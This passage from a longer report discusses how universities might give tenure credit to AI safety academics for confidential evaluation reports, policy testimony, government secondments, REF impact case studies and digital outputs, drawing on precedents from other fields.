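People who find security flaws in software usually tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. The flaw gets a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and the record has an optional field for crediting the people who found, reported or analysed it.

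AI evaluators could copy much of this, particularly the fixed deadline and crediting the finder by name. A CVE number shows that a flaw existed, but not that finding it took a new idea. There is little documentation of how much weight tenure committees give these records. Academics in computer security usually write a refereed paper as well, once the vendor has had time to respond. Deciding when to publish may be harder for AI models. Developers can often fix a software bug completely, but they may only reduce a model's tendency to misbehave, so there may be no date after which it is clearly safe to publish everything.

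NASA shows how reports can make their level of review clear. It divides them into series and explains the differences in a standard notice inside each report. The notice describes a Technical Publication as NASA's counterpart of a peer-reviewed formal paper, and a Technical Memorandum as containing preliminary or specialised findings. Tenure committee members from other fields can quickly understand that distinction. AI institutes could easily do the same. Until they do, candidates should state in their CVs who reviewed each report and whether those reviewers could have stopped its release.

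### Remedies and what they cost

For most assistant professors, the best remedy is a companion paper on the method. It can explain how the team designed the tests and checked the scoring without revealing what the company's model did. Refereed venues such as the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets Track accept red-teaming methods. Contracts should allow for this paper from the start. Indiana University's *Research Funding Imposing Restrictions on Publication* describes negotiating terms that let professors publish their own intellectual contribution and restrict only what the sponsor supplied. The paper takes several months, and it leaves out the findings that may have mattered most. It also isn't an option if the method is dangerous to publish or if the team only ran standard tests.

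Delaying publication preserves the findings, but the delay can run past the tenure decision. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* allows delays of up to 60 days for a sponsor to comment, which would rarely harm a tenure case. Syracuse University's *Classified or Proprietary Research* generally rules out projects with restrictions longer than 36 months. A report held for that long from the end of a professor's third year would come out at the end of the sixth, after the department had put the case forward, and the model it evaluated would probably no longer be in use.

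The organisation that issues a report can also commission an independent review. A government institute, for example, might ask two outside experts to read the full report, then publish their comments with the public version. METR did something similar for Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which the reviewers had both the redacted and unredacted drafts. A candidate could cite such a review as evidence of quality, although the issuing body usually picks the reviewers, and they may find serious faults. The reviewers should also say how much they saw. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark conclusions that drew on non-public evidence, and noted that it had not reviewed whether leaving that evidence out of the report was appropriate.

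A letter from the company that received the report takes little effort to write and can reach the committee even if the report can't. But a letter with only "we were satisfied with the work" gives the committee little more information than the sponsors' comments in Alaska. A useful letter would explain what the candidate personally found, how the company confirmed it, and what the company changed as a result. Even then, the writer may have bought the work or want to keep on good terms with the evaluator, so the committee shouldn't treat the letter as an independent judgement of scholarship.

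Finally, the candidate can ask the recipient to approve a public summary. METR wrote private reports for the companies in its first Frontier Risk Report, and they could then approve the non-public evidence it wanted to use, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A one-page summary makes the project's existence and general conclusions public and gives letter writers something to discuss. However, it rarely contains enough evidence to check the conclusions, and a company may approve only the flattering ones. A candidate should ask for at least a summary, though it won't make the confidential report count as a publication.

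### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is accessible, but it is hard to work out who did what. The report summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. According to the think tank IISD, the UK government commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal chaired it. Of the 33 other people in its writing roles, 18 were at universities (14) or research institutes such as Inria (4).

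The opening pages group people by role, which most large reports don't do. The last column below suggests what people in each role could fairly claim.

| Role | People | A fair claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Ultimate responsibility for the report |
| Lead writers and chapter leads | 5 | Leading the writing of the report or a chapter |
| Core writers and writing group | 28 | Writing particular sections |
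| Advisers to the Chair | 2 | Helping to plan the report, then consulting for its team |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Expert review of the full draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | Technical feedback, as the nominee of a country or international organisation |

These add up to 92 people. The preprint of the report by Bengio and colleagues also has 92 authors, which suggests that it lists advisers and panel members as authors too. Liming Zhu is among the authors, and Australia's Department of Industry (2025, updated 2026) lists Zhu as the country's representative on the panel. If the lists match, 58 of the 92 authors (63%) advised on the report or reviewed it but had no writing role. A committee that sees only "co-author" on a CV can't tell which group the candidate was in.

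Outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the report. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society then reviewed a consolidated draft. This is more scrutiny than most journal articles get, but the writing team had full discretion over the content, including which comments to use, whereas an independent journal editor can reject a paper. A candidate at the University of Illinois should describe this process and let the department decide whether the report earns the asterisk for stringent peer review.

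A member of the writing group could write, "One of 28 members of the core writing team and writing group; drafted the section on cyberattacks." The published list doesn't match writers to sections, so a lead writer would need to confirm in a letter who drafted the section. The candidate shouldn't present the report's conclusions as their own, because under its disclaimer the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. The report summarises existing research rather than reporting new experiments, so the dossier should clearly present it as what Boyer calls integration. It does very well on WPI's three tests, because anyone can read it, criticise it and, under an open government licence, reuse it.

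### Whether this is only service or consulting

A sceptical colleague might object that these reports answer a client's question with existing methods and mainly benefit the client. If the author also received a fee, the colleague might add, tenure credit would reward the same work twice. Many universities would count such a report as service.

One precedent is the Naval Postgraduate School, which has to reward consulting for the Navy. The Department of the Navy's *Policies Concerning the Naval Postgraduate School* (2014) requires decisions on pay, promotion and tenure there to emphasise the application of knowledge to the missions of the Navy and Marine Corps, alongside teaching and contributions to knowledge. The precedent is limited because the school exists to make the Navy more effective, whereas testing a company's model isn't part of most universities' purpose.

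Universities already count research that companies and governments fund through grants, so payment alone is a weak reason to exclude evaluation work. It matters more whether the academic had a say in the question and could publish the answer. A professor who runs a developer's own tests on its new model and sends back the scores is consulting, even if unpaid. It is research, even if the developer paid for it, when the professor finds that a whole class of tests misses a certain kind of failure, shows why, and publishes enough for others to repeat the work. Much of what AI safety academics do is probably a mixture, in which case the dossier can list the new method under research and the routine testing under service.

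## Testimony, advisory roles and government posts

Governments often ask academics who study AI for advice. The work ranges from a two-page consultation response to a full-time job in an AI institute. Universities usually classify all of it as service, as Alperin and colleagues found for public-facing work in general.

This label is often fair, because much of the advice only explains existing findings. But colleagues may also apply it to advice that contains new research, which is a problem for a tenure candidate.

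### When policy work can count as research

A candidate has a good case for listing policy work as research if it draws on their own findings, produced a public document, and can be shown to have affected what someone did. For example, a professor might discover that a common safety test gives different results when its questions are reworded, and describe the experiment in written evidence to a parliamentary committee. The work would meet all three conditions if the committee then recommended that regulators vary the wording of their tests.

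The most important condition is a link to the candidate's own findings. Britain applies a similar test in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), its national assessment of university research. Under the guidance from REF 2029 (2025), the team running the next round, a university can claim credit for expert testimony or advice only if the advice, or the academic's appointment as an adviser, drew "materially and distinctly" on research done there, not just on general expertise.

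Private advice has the same problem as a confidential report, but the candidate can sometimes publish the analysis behind it without revealing who asked for the advice.

Evidence of use is the least essential of the three. New analysis in a written submission is research even if the committee ignores it, just as an uncited paper is still research. But a department has little reason to prefer an ignored submission to a refereed paper on the same findings, so the candidate should usually write the paper too.

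Laurie Leshin told the National Academies workshop that the University at Buffalo changed its promotion policies in 2024 to include civic engagement as research and widened its pool of external reviewers. Holmes-Henderson and Lewin (2025) found in *How and where is policy engagement recognised and rewarded in Higher Education* that promotion criteria in England did not consistently reflect policy engagement. The Universities Policy Engagement Network (UPEN) reports that universities often place it under academic citizenship, impact, knowledge exchange or public engagement. A British candidate who can't find "policy" in the criteria can look for those terms instead.

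### What each form leaves behind

The times in this table are rough guesses, as there seem to be few good figures. According to a survey that UPEN describes, academics need better guidance from their universities on how long policy work takes.

| Form | What it leaves | Who can vouch for it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | A signed document, usually public | Committee staff; any expert who reads it | 2–10 days |
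| Oral testimony | A transcript and often a video | Committee members or staff | 2–5 days, with preparation |
| Consultation response | A document that the agency may or may not publish | The official who ran the consultation | 1–5 days |
| Advisory committee | A membership list, minutes and sometimes a joint report | The chair or secretary | 5–30 days a year |
| Secondment to an agency or AI institute | Anything from a public report to no text at all | The candidate's supervisor there | Months or years |

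Written testimony is the easiest of these to present as research, because it has room for data and methods. But it has its own conventions, and a submission written like a journal article may go unread. One solution is a short main text for the committee with a technical appendix for specialists. The candidate should also check the committee's final report, which may cite the submission and explain what the members took from it.

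Oral testimony leaves less room for evidence, but it shows that someone thought the witness worth hearing. An invitation is only modest evidence of standing, because committee staff may also have picked the witness to balance the views on a panel. Public records can help a tenure committee verify an appearance quickly. For example, the EEOC, the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, has a witness page for the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian with a biography and academic title.

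Anyone can usually answer a public consultation, so a response is weak evidence of its author's reputation. Its value depends on what it contains and what the agency did with it. Agencies sometimes publish a summary of the responses and the changes they made. If the agency adopted a suggestion that only one respondent made, that is unusually clear evidence of influence.

Membership of an advisory committee shows that a government trusted the candidate's judgement. Minutes may list who attended but not who persuaded whom, and members normally share responsibility for any report, so the chair is the best person to describe what a particular member contributed, preferably soon after the work ends.

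A secondment, or temporary posting to another organisation, takes by far the most time of these forms of policy work and is the hardest to assess from outside. Someone on secondment may spend a year designing a public method for testing AI models, or may spend it attending meetings and writing confidential briefings. Before accepting a secondment, an untenured professor should try to get agreement that at least one public document will name them as an author.

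Smaller policy commitments, such as testimony, fit easily into an academic career. Five working days of testimony a year would take 30 days over a six-year probation, about 2% of a professor's working time. Most scholars seem to prefer commitments of this size. *Cult of the Relevant* reports a 2019 survey of 971 international relations scholars in the United States. They engaged with policy a good deal, but largely on their own terms and through activities that also suited their careers. AI safety academics may behave differently, since governments have been recruiting them for full-time technical work.

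Candidates who advise policymakers rarely change a policy debate fundamentally. UPEN compares the chance of doing so to that of publishing in *Nature*. Most advice changes policy a little, or helps officials avoid a mistake without anyone else hearing about it.

### Five academics who advised or joined governments

The five people in the table had academic posts when they advised a government on AI or joined one to work on it. Public accounts of their roles generally give their academic rank but not their tenure status, so the last column separates what is known from what is likely.

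| Academic | Academic post | Government role | Tenure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Professor, Brown University | White House science office, 15 months to August 2022 | Not reported; likely, given his rank |
| Alondra Nelson | Faculty member, Institute for Advanced Study | Helped lead the White House science office; left in February 2023 | Not reported |
| Yarin Gal | Associate professor, University of Oxford | Research director, UK Frontier AI Taskforce, from 2023 | No US-style tenure in Britain |
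| David Krueger | Assistant professor, University of Cambridge | Worked with the Taskforce before the November 2023 AI Safety Summit | No US-style tenure in Britain |
| Yoshua Bengio | Full professor, University of Montreal | Member of the Taskforce's advisory board, 2023 | Not reported; likely, given his rank |

Venkatasubramanian's government post is unusually well documented. Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022) reports that he co-authored the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which followed 14 months of research and collaboration. He told the university that what makes sense for health diagnostic tools doesn't really work for tools used in courtrooms, an observation that could become a research question. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science* (2022) reports that on his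 return he planned a course on algorithmic fairness and a new research centre. The post therefore fed into his later teaching and research, though this doesn't show how Brown weighed it in any personnel decision.

Tech Newsday's *OSTP chief Alondra Nelson announces plans to step down* (2023) reports that Nelson was returning to her faculty position in Princeton.

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Yarin Gal would keep his Oxford post while serving as its research director. The Taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, whose profile *Yarin Gal* still lists him as research director, while the University of Oxford's profile *Yarin Gal* lists him as an associate professor. Holding both posts can keep an academic's research group running, but the academic and the university need to agree on how to divide the academic's time and who may publish the results.

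Krueger was the only assistant professor of the five. He was to work with the Taskforce as it planned its research, and the summit was then only eight weeks away. He has since become a professor at Montreal, but that doesn't show whether or how advising the government affected his career.

The careers of five prominent people can't show how risky policy work is, because university press releases are much less likely to mention someone who spent two years in a ministry and then failed to get tenure. The list also over-represents senior people, whose careers were less at risk.

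### Leave and the tenure clock

Nine months away takes up 12.5% of a six-year tenure clock if the clock isn't paused. A 15-month post like Venkatasubramanian's would take up nearly 21%, and a two-year post would take up a third.

The actual loss of time can be larger. If the department puts the case forward at the start of year six, the candidate has only about 60 months to build a record, and nine months is 15% of that. The candidate may also need a few months after returning to recruit students and restart experiments. But someone who does publishable research in the post loses less time than this.

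Pausing the tenure clock removes most of this disadvantage, but universities differ in when they allow it. Carnegie Mellon's generous policy, *Public Service Leaves* (1991), lets an untenured professor on approved public service leave ask to stop the clock for up to the length of the leave. The university grants the request automatically if the professor's public service pauses total no more than two years. Beyond that, the provost decides after hearing from the dean and a faculty committee, and the total cannot exceed four years.

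The University of Illinois (2019) policy counts unpaid leave towards probation if the professor can continue their scholarship at a level comparable to, or better than, what would be possible without the leave. It doesn't count leave that makes their work harder to do. A professor who spends nine months running experiments at an AI institute may therefore get no pause in their probation, while one who spends that time drafting regulations probably has a stronger claim to one. The professor must ask for the pause when requesting the leave. They can't reverse it once it's approved, and the university won't normally grant one afterwards.

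Stony Brook University's *Guidelines Regarding Extension of Time-to-Tenure* list full-time scholarly work in government among the reasons for unpaid leave and an extension. The provost has discretion, and each interruption can last up to a year.

The American Association of University Professors, which issues widely used advice on tenure, also distinguishes between kinds of leave. Its *Recommended Institutional Regulations on Academic Freedom and Tenure* recommends counting scholarly leave of a year or less towards the probationary period. *Professors and Political Activity* recommends written terms for leave to take part in politics, and does not require that time to count. A post at an AI institute could resemble either kind, so the candidate should find out how the university will classify it before accepting.

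A pause in the tenure clock helps only if reviewers take it into account. An external reviewer who sees that a candidate earned a doctorate eight years ago may expect eight years of papers. University of Waterloo's *Extension Clause to tenure Clock* provides standard wording for asking referees to judge the candidate as if the candidate had been there for the usual period. Stony Brook also applies the same standards it would without an extension. Other departments could put a similar sentence in their letters to referees.

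### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Many American academics join federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets universities lend staff to the government. The federal Office of Personnel Management sets out the terms in its guide, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. The professor must first have held a career position at the university for at least 90 days. The agency can pay all, some or none of the costs.

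Part-time assignments are also possible and may suit assistant professors better. One day a week for nine months is about 1.8 months of full-time work, or 2.5% of a six-year tenure clock.

The professor, the university and the agency sign a written agreement before the assignment begins. According to the guide, the agreement should entitle the professor to return to the same job or one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. This protects an assistant professor's existing position but doesn't promise tenure. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (eCFR, 2006) allows either organisation to end the assignment at any time. The assignment also ends automatically if the professor's employment at the university does, so a professor who is denied tenure could lose both jobs at once.

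The regulation has no provision on tenure clocks, so the university's own policy applies. The right policy may be hard to find. The rules at Illinois and Stony Brook concern leave without pay, but academics on IPA assignments often stay on the university's payroll. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), they remain employees of their universities, and NSF reimburses most of their salaries and benefits. EPTA's *National Science Foundation* puts IPA appointees at about 12% of the agency's workforce between 2008 and 2017. A university should be able to say how it has treated earlier cases.

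The agreement must also cover the goals of the assignment and how the professor will use what they learned once they return. This is a good place to include a public report or permission to publish a method. A goal written into an agreement that all three parties signed is better evidence for a tenure committee than the candidate's later recollection.

During the assignment, federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars a professor from taking part in government matters in which their university has a financial interest, which could exclude them from decisions on some grants. The law also prohibits them from disclosing confidential information, so they may be unable to include some of their best work in their tenure dossier.

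Conditions can change after the professor has moved. In April 2025, *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* (Harvey and Hiar, 2025) reported that a travel freeze was keeping NSF staff from some basic duties and might drive out academics on loan. Before leaving, a professor should ask what would happen to the tenure-clock pause if they came back early.

### Evidence that someone used the work

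Researchers often lack consistent ways to measure their influence on policy, according to ANZSOG's *How can researchers have greater policy impact?* (2026), which summarises a journal article. Candidates usually have to combine several kinds of evidence.

#### Policy citations

A policy citation is a reference to a scholar's work in a government, parliamentary or think-tank document. Databases such as Overton collect these documents and match their references to research papers. A tenure candidate can use these databases to find citations they didn't know about, including ones from other countries.

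In *How universities can tell when their research is shaping policy*, Max Crowley of Penn State University warns that counts and mentions alone don't show whether research is shaping decisions. Suppose a search finds 40 documents that cite a candidate's work. Twenty-five are think-tank reports, five are translations or duplicates, and ten come from governments or parliaments. In four of those ten, the candidate's finding supports a recommendation. The dossier should feature those four, quote the relevant passages, and give the total only as background. It should also leave out or mark any document the candidate helped to write.

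Citation searches miss spoken advice, confidential papers and public documents that use an idea without a reference. For example, CCC (2023), a computing research body, reported that a White House action later repeated, almost word for word, the definition of algorithmic discrimination in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Matching text like this is much stronger evidence of use than a typical citation, but a database that looks for references to papers could easily miss it.

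#### Letters from officials

A letter from an official can explain what the documents leave out. A useful letter describes the decision, what the candidate contributed, and what the government would probably have done without that contribution. The civil servant who drafted the policy is usually a better source than the minister who announced it. Candidates should request the letter soon after the work ends, because officials change jobs and may lose access to their files.

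REF case studies offer a good format for supporting evidence. In each one, the university lists up to ten sources from outside the institution and matches each source to the claim it supports. A tenure candidate could do the same on one page, putting the revised guidance beside the claim "the agency changed its testing guidance" and an official's letter beside "our experiment prompted the change."

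### Impact case studies in the United Kingdom

British universities have a direct financial reason to value policy work. The REF informs how around £2 billion a year in research funding is distributed, and part of each department's result depends on impact case studies. These are short accounts of how research done at the university affected something outside academia, such as a law, a public service, health, culture or the economy.

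Impact counted for 25% of the assessment in 2021, up from 20% in the previous round, according to NCCPE's *Research Excellence Framework (REF)*. According to the REF 2029 announcement, it will stay at 25% but be renamed "Engagement and Impact", while contributions to knowledge will count for 55% and strategy, people and research environment for 20%. If funding followed these weights exactly, impact would determine about £500 million a year.

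A department with the equivalent of 30 full-time staff must submit three case studies, each worth about 8% of its overall assessment. A professor whose research changed how the government tests AI models could therefore be very valuable to such a department. REF 2029's organisers acknowledge in their slides, *Engagement and Impact Guidance* (2026), that the link to funding "inevitably drives behaviour".

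The professor may still benefit little. REF panels assess the impact of the department's research, not that of individuals, and the funding goes to the university. The REF does not require promotion committees to reward the person whose work made the case possible. The new submission form has a section for naming people who helped create the impact, and the organisers will publish those names, but the section is only for recognition and earns no marks.

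When an academic changes universities, the REF credit for their work can stay with the old one. Suppose an academic develops a testing method at one university, moves to another in 2026, and persuades a regulator to adopt the method in 2027. The first university can submit the case study because the research took place there. The second can submit one only if new research done there also made a distinct and material contribution. Otherwise it gets no REF money for the regulator's decision, though its promotion committee can still reward the academic for it.

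The REF is better suited than an ordinary tenure review to assessing confidential AI safety work. Universities can submit confidential case studies if the organisation concerned agrees. Assessors must keep them confidential, and the organisers are arranging a secure route for classified material. Few tenure committees have similar arrangements. A candidate whose university has submitted a confidential case could ask whether the university may tell the promotion committee that the case exists and describe it in general terms.

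### Objections to giving credit

Research can influence policy without being good. Officials may adopt a weak study because it is simple, arrives at the right moment or supports what they already wanted to do. The REF has also relaxed its quality requirement for case studies. In 2021, the research behind a case study had to reach at least two stars on the REF's quality scale, but for 2029 it only has to meet the REF's definition of research. The change lets universities submit useful local work, but a case study is no longer evidence that the research met the two-star standard. Tenure committees can judge quality and influence separately by asking external experts to assess the method and findings, and officials to describe how they used the work.

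It is also hard to prove whose work led to a policy. In the Blueprint's case, the matching text shows that the White House used the document, but not who wrote the definition. Fast Track Impact, a British organisation that trains researchers, stresses that research is only one of many things that shape policy. At the National Academies workshop, Elyse Aurbach of Michigan State University said that real-world effects often take years and involve many contributors, so evaluations frequently measure potential instead.

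Candidates can address doubts about attribution by making narrower claims. "I supplied the experiment that led the agency to add a second test" is much easier to defend than "I shaped national AI policy". Under the REF's standard, the impact must have been absent or significantly reduced without the research, which allows for other causes. A candidate can meet that standard with dated drafts, the final text and a letter from someone who saw the change happen.

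A professor who campaigns for a policy may find it harder to assess the evidence fairly. Roger Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, recounts how a petition on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, damaged the National Academy of Sciences' chances of giving independent advice on the programme. Pielke also cites a 2023 experiment in which learning of *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal. Both cases are about institutions, and one professor's testimony probably has a much smaller effect.

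Research can be sound even if the researcher takes a side, and a committee that penalised unpopular conclusions would threaten academic freedom. Committees can ask whether the candidate described the uncertainties, disclosed relevant funding and separated findings from recommendations. Testimony that includes evidence against the candidate's preferred policy is a particularly good sign. Committees should apply the same standard whichever party invited the witness. Carnegie Mellon's leave policy similarly commits the university to avoiding actual or perceived political bias.

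### Effects on academic careers

Direct evidence is scarce. *Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (2025) describes earlier studies as mostly surveys. These suggest that policy work brings wider networks and new opportunities, but they also raise concerns about weak support from institutions.

Times Higher Education's *Policy impact undervalued by universities, say social scientists* (2025) reports on a more recent survey by Sage, an academic publisher, of 1,805 social scientists around the world. Only 37% agreed that their institution would promote or give tenure to someone for applying research outside academia, and only 28% thought such efforts would bring them more research funding from their institution. The survey measured respondents' beliefs rather than universities' actual decisions, and computer scientists may have different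 experiences.

American academics report similar frustrations. At the National Academies workshop, Kaia Motter of the publisher Springer Nature said that the United States leads in policy citations but that many of its researchers feel their work with societal and economic impact gets too little recognition. Kate Weber of the University of Southern California described researchers who work with communities before tenure despite warnings that it could be a distraction. Overton, which sells access to its policy-citation database and so has an interest in the subject, quotes a New York University professor who complained that American hiring and promotion have no place for policy engagement.

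There is better evidence that government posts benefit a professor's colleagues. Hoenen and Kolympiris (2020), in *The value of insiders as mentors*, studied academics who returned to their universities after a temporary post at the NSF. Within two years, new assistant professors in their departments were more likely to win small and medium-sized grants than academics in three comparison groups, apparently because the returning colleague mentored them. A professor asking for leave can use this to argue that the department will benefit too. The result may not apply to an AI institute that awards few grants, and it doesn't show that the returning academics were more likely to be promoted.

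Demand for academic advice is growing. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026) reports that more researchers are interested in policy and that the university teams supporting them have more resources, but cautions that more activity isn't necessarily more effective. An untenured professor can expect plenty of invitations, and probably some help from the university in accepting them. Until there is better evidence that tenure committees reward this work, it seems safest to accept short commitments that draw on existing research, and to take a long post only with a paused tenure clock and a public text agreed in advance.

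## Standards from other fields

Several fields outside computing have written rules for judging websites, exhibitions, testimony and start-up companies. Computing departments don't have to follow these rules, but when a department's policy doesn't mention a type of output, a candidate can propose wording from another field's rules. Colleagues may accept a precedent more readily than a rule the candidate made up.

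### Digital work in literature and writing studies

By the late 1990s, scholars of literature and writing were producing online archives, websites and software with no printed equivalent, but their tenure committees were used to books and articles. Two American associations responded with advice. The Conference on College Composition and Communication's *CCCC Promotion and Tenure Guidelines for Work with Technology* (1998, revised in 2015) covers teachers of writing. The Modern Language Association's *Guidelines for Evaluating Work in Digital Humanities and Digital Media* (2012, first issued in 2000) covers languages and literature.

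Both associations want committees to judge work in the medium its makers intended, for example by using a website rather than reading a printout of it. They also recommend that a department hiring someone for their digital expertise put that work in the job description and explain how it will give credit for it. Candidates should ask about this while negotiating the job, when they have the most bargaining power. If nobody on campus can judge the work, the department should find reviewers elsewhere.

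The writing teachers set a stricter test for research. Digital work must offer something new or a useful synthesis, appear in a suitable venue and undergo scholarly peer review, so a software library without peer review would probably fail. The Modern Language Association has candidates explain the results, theory and rigour of their work, and accepts evidence such as funding, reviews and adoption by others. It also recommends proportional credit in more than one area when a project spans research, teaching and service. That would suit a testing tool that both the candidate's students and a regulator use.

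The Modern Language Association replaced its guidelines for evaluating digital scholarship in September 2024. Liu (2024), in *New MLA "Guidelines for Evaluating Digital Scholarship"*, lists new or extended advice on peer review, collaboration, people who are part scholar and part staff, and "evergreen" work, which has no final version. Most benchmarks and software libraries fit this description of evergreen work, so AI safety academics should cite the new guidelines.

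Some departments have adopted this advice. The English department at North Carolina State University follows the association's recommendations when it evaluates websites, archives and tools, according to a policy reproduced by Wake Forest University. But Booth (2024), in *Just Not That into You*, takes the steady release of new standards over 25 years as a sign that digital work still doesn't get proper credit. Booth blames resistance from gatekeepers as well as changing technology.

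### History and sociology

Historians have gone further by also accepting peer review after publication. History departments traditionally counted textbooks, reference works, op-eds and expert testimony as service, partly because no referee had approved them in advance. The American Historical Association (2023) rejected that reasoning: "All historical work can be peer reviewed, whether before or after publication." For example, a department can send a historian's congressional testimony to experts as part of the promotion review and count it as scholarship if the experts judge it good enough.

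The association insists that standards stay the same. Departments still decide how much work they expect, and not every op-ed counts as scholarship. Candidates can be asked for a short memo relating the work to earlier research. The association also proposes five categories for evaluating the work, which the last column of the table adapts to AI.

| Category | What the historian explains | Equivalent for an AI benchmark |
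|---|---|---|
| Genre and dissemination | Why this format suits the project | Why the question needs a test that others can run |
| Argument and documentation | What sources support the work, even if the format has no room for citations | Where the questions and answer key came from |
| Impact and influence | Why a particular measure reflects scholarly influence | Who ran the benchmark and what they learned |
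| Current and future trajectory | The state of the project at the start and end of the review period | What the candidate added or corrected in that time |
| Collaboration | How the team worked and what the historian did | Who designed the tasks, wrote the code and checked the scoring |

The association also cautions that public work can become influential through marketing, money, sensational presentation or an appeal to prejudice, and it advises evaluators to examine how a work became influential. This is good advice for AI safety, where an alarming result about a famous model may get press coverage whether or not the experiment was sound.

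It is too early to tell what effect the 2023 guidelines have had. The American Historical Association acknowledged that departments had adopted its earlier guidelines unevenly. A roundtable at its annual meeting two years later discussed the challenges of implementing the new ones (American Historical Association, 2025). The association's programme credits them with starting conversations in departments, but this does not show that tenure decisions have changed (American Historical Association, 2026). The historian Gregory Smoak, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Reward historians for doing public-facing work, AHA says*, saw only "incremental" progress since a 2010 report.

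*What Counts?* (McCall, Hetland and colleagues, 2016) is the American Sociological Association's report on how to judge blogs, newspaper articles, policy briefs and other public communication. It recommends considering the type of content, its rigour and its public impact.

Content can range from original research to opinion, but its grounding in sociological research matters most. To be rigorous, the work must meet the standards of both the discipline and its audience. For example, a policy brief may have to fit on one page, and people in health care may consider statistics more than three years old out of date. No single number is enough to show impact, so McCall and colleagues favour letters from people outside academia whom the work affected.

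McCall and colleagues suggest that such letters could even be a form of peer review after publication. This seems too generous, since officials can vouch for a report's influence but often not for its methods. The historians' version is safer because experts review the work, which McCall and colleagues call the gold standard. They don't claim to have definitive answers, and their examples of uptake are modest. The University of Minnesota and Virginia Tech had added places for public engagement to their CV and dossier forms.

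### Community-engaged scholarship

Community-engaged scholars do research with a partner outside the university, such as a health agency or a town library. They may spend a year building trust before they collect any data, and a committee that counts articles will credit them with little work for that year. The research may produce a report for the partner as well as an article.

The University of Iowa's *Assessing Community-Engaged Scholarship and Teaching in Promotion and Tenure* (2025) addresses this by having reviewers consider process, product and impact together:

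- Process covers how the scholar and the partner worked together. Candidates should record meetings and explain what the partner contributed at each stage.
- Products include legislative testimony, writing for the public and materials for partners, as well as journal articles.
- Impact can be a contribution to the discipline, a change in policy because of the research, or new funding or skills for the partner.

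Iowa's procedure may be more useful to other universities than these definitions. The candidate raises the subject of unusual outputs with the head of department by the first-year review. After the third-year review, they sign a memorandum that lists any such outputs and explains how reviewers should assess each one and why it belongs in the dossier. The memorandum goes into the dossier so that committees higher up can see what the department agreed to. Candidates can add up to three items that aren't publications in their field, such as a policy they contributed to.

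If engaged work is a substantial part of the record, at least one external reviewer should have expertise in it. The University of Iowa's *Sample Addendum to External Review Letter for Community-Engaged Scholarship* (2025) also gives departments a paragraph to send to all reviewers. It explains that the dossier may differ from what is typical in their field, and that the extra materials are "not merely addenda" to the candidate's research. A computing department could adapt the paragraph for software in a few minutes.

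According to a talk summarised by the National Academies, the University of Oklahoma lists eight characteristics of excellent engaged scholarship, including preparation, rigour, community engagement, impactful results, effective dissemination and ethical responsibility. *Making the best case for community-engaged scholarship in promotion and tenure review* (Seifer, 2007) draws on another set of eight from a group of health scholars. A University of Victoria rubric builds on six criteria that Charles Glassick and colleagues published in 1997: clear goals, adequate preparation, appropriate methods, significant results, effective presentation and reflective critique.

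Glassick's criteria are probably the easiest to borrow, because they don't depend on the format of the work or on having a community partner. Rutgers' *Evaluating Publicly- and Community-Engaged Scholarship* adds the practical question of whether independent experts can evaluate the specific products.

Even universities publicly committed to engagement find these standards hard to apply. AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, describes interviews with review committee members at research universities that had recently earned a national designation for community engagement. The main barriers were guidelines without a clear definition, narrow ideas of what research is, and disagreement about which outputs count. University-wide rules often promoted engagement while school and department rules did not. ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies, reports that revised tenure rules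 at the University of Minnesota required every department to issue its own statement. Each department must therefore take a position, though some positions may be unhelpful.

### Agricultural extension and entrepreneurship

Through agricultural extension, American public universities bring research to farmers and other users. Extension staff have long written practical guides, so their work is a natural comparison for an academic who writes testing guides for companies or regulators. Virginia Tech's dossier template, as McCall and colleagues described it in 2016, had a line for extension publications such as trade journals, newsletters and websites. But it listed them under service and outreach rather than research, and it didn't include a standard for judging their quality.

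Advocates of entrepreneurship complain that professors get credit for a discovery but not for turning it into something people can use. Oregon State University led a coalition on promotion, tenure, innovation and entrepreneurship (PTIE), funded by a $438,000 grant from the National Science Foundation. Lundeberg reports in *Oregon State University leads push to include innovation, entrepreneurship in faculty promotion* that representatives of 67 universities and 13 national organisations unanimously approved the coalition's recommendations in 2020.

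PTIE's list of research outputs comes closer than any other rule in this section to naming what AI safety academics make. Inside Higher Ed quotes it as including patents, software copyrights and "novel data products". The list also includes trade secrets and know-how, so a professor could in principle get research credit for a confidential testing method. This conflicts with WPI's rule that scholarship has to be public, and a committee would still need some way to check the method. Policy work is less likely to get research credit. Rich Carter, the chemist who led the project, gave the example of a professor who helps a government reform a policy, and classed that work as service.

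According to the National Academies, West Virginia University recognises entrepreneurial work and treats artifacts such as business plans as documents that reviewers can evaluate. Other fields could do the same, since a design document for an evaluation tool gives an expert at least as much to assess as a business plan does.

PTIE's list is more useful for deciding what kinds of work can count than for deciding how good the work has to be. The coalition is working with the National Academy of Inventors on a searchable database of external reviewers, which could help departments find someone qualified to judge the work.

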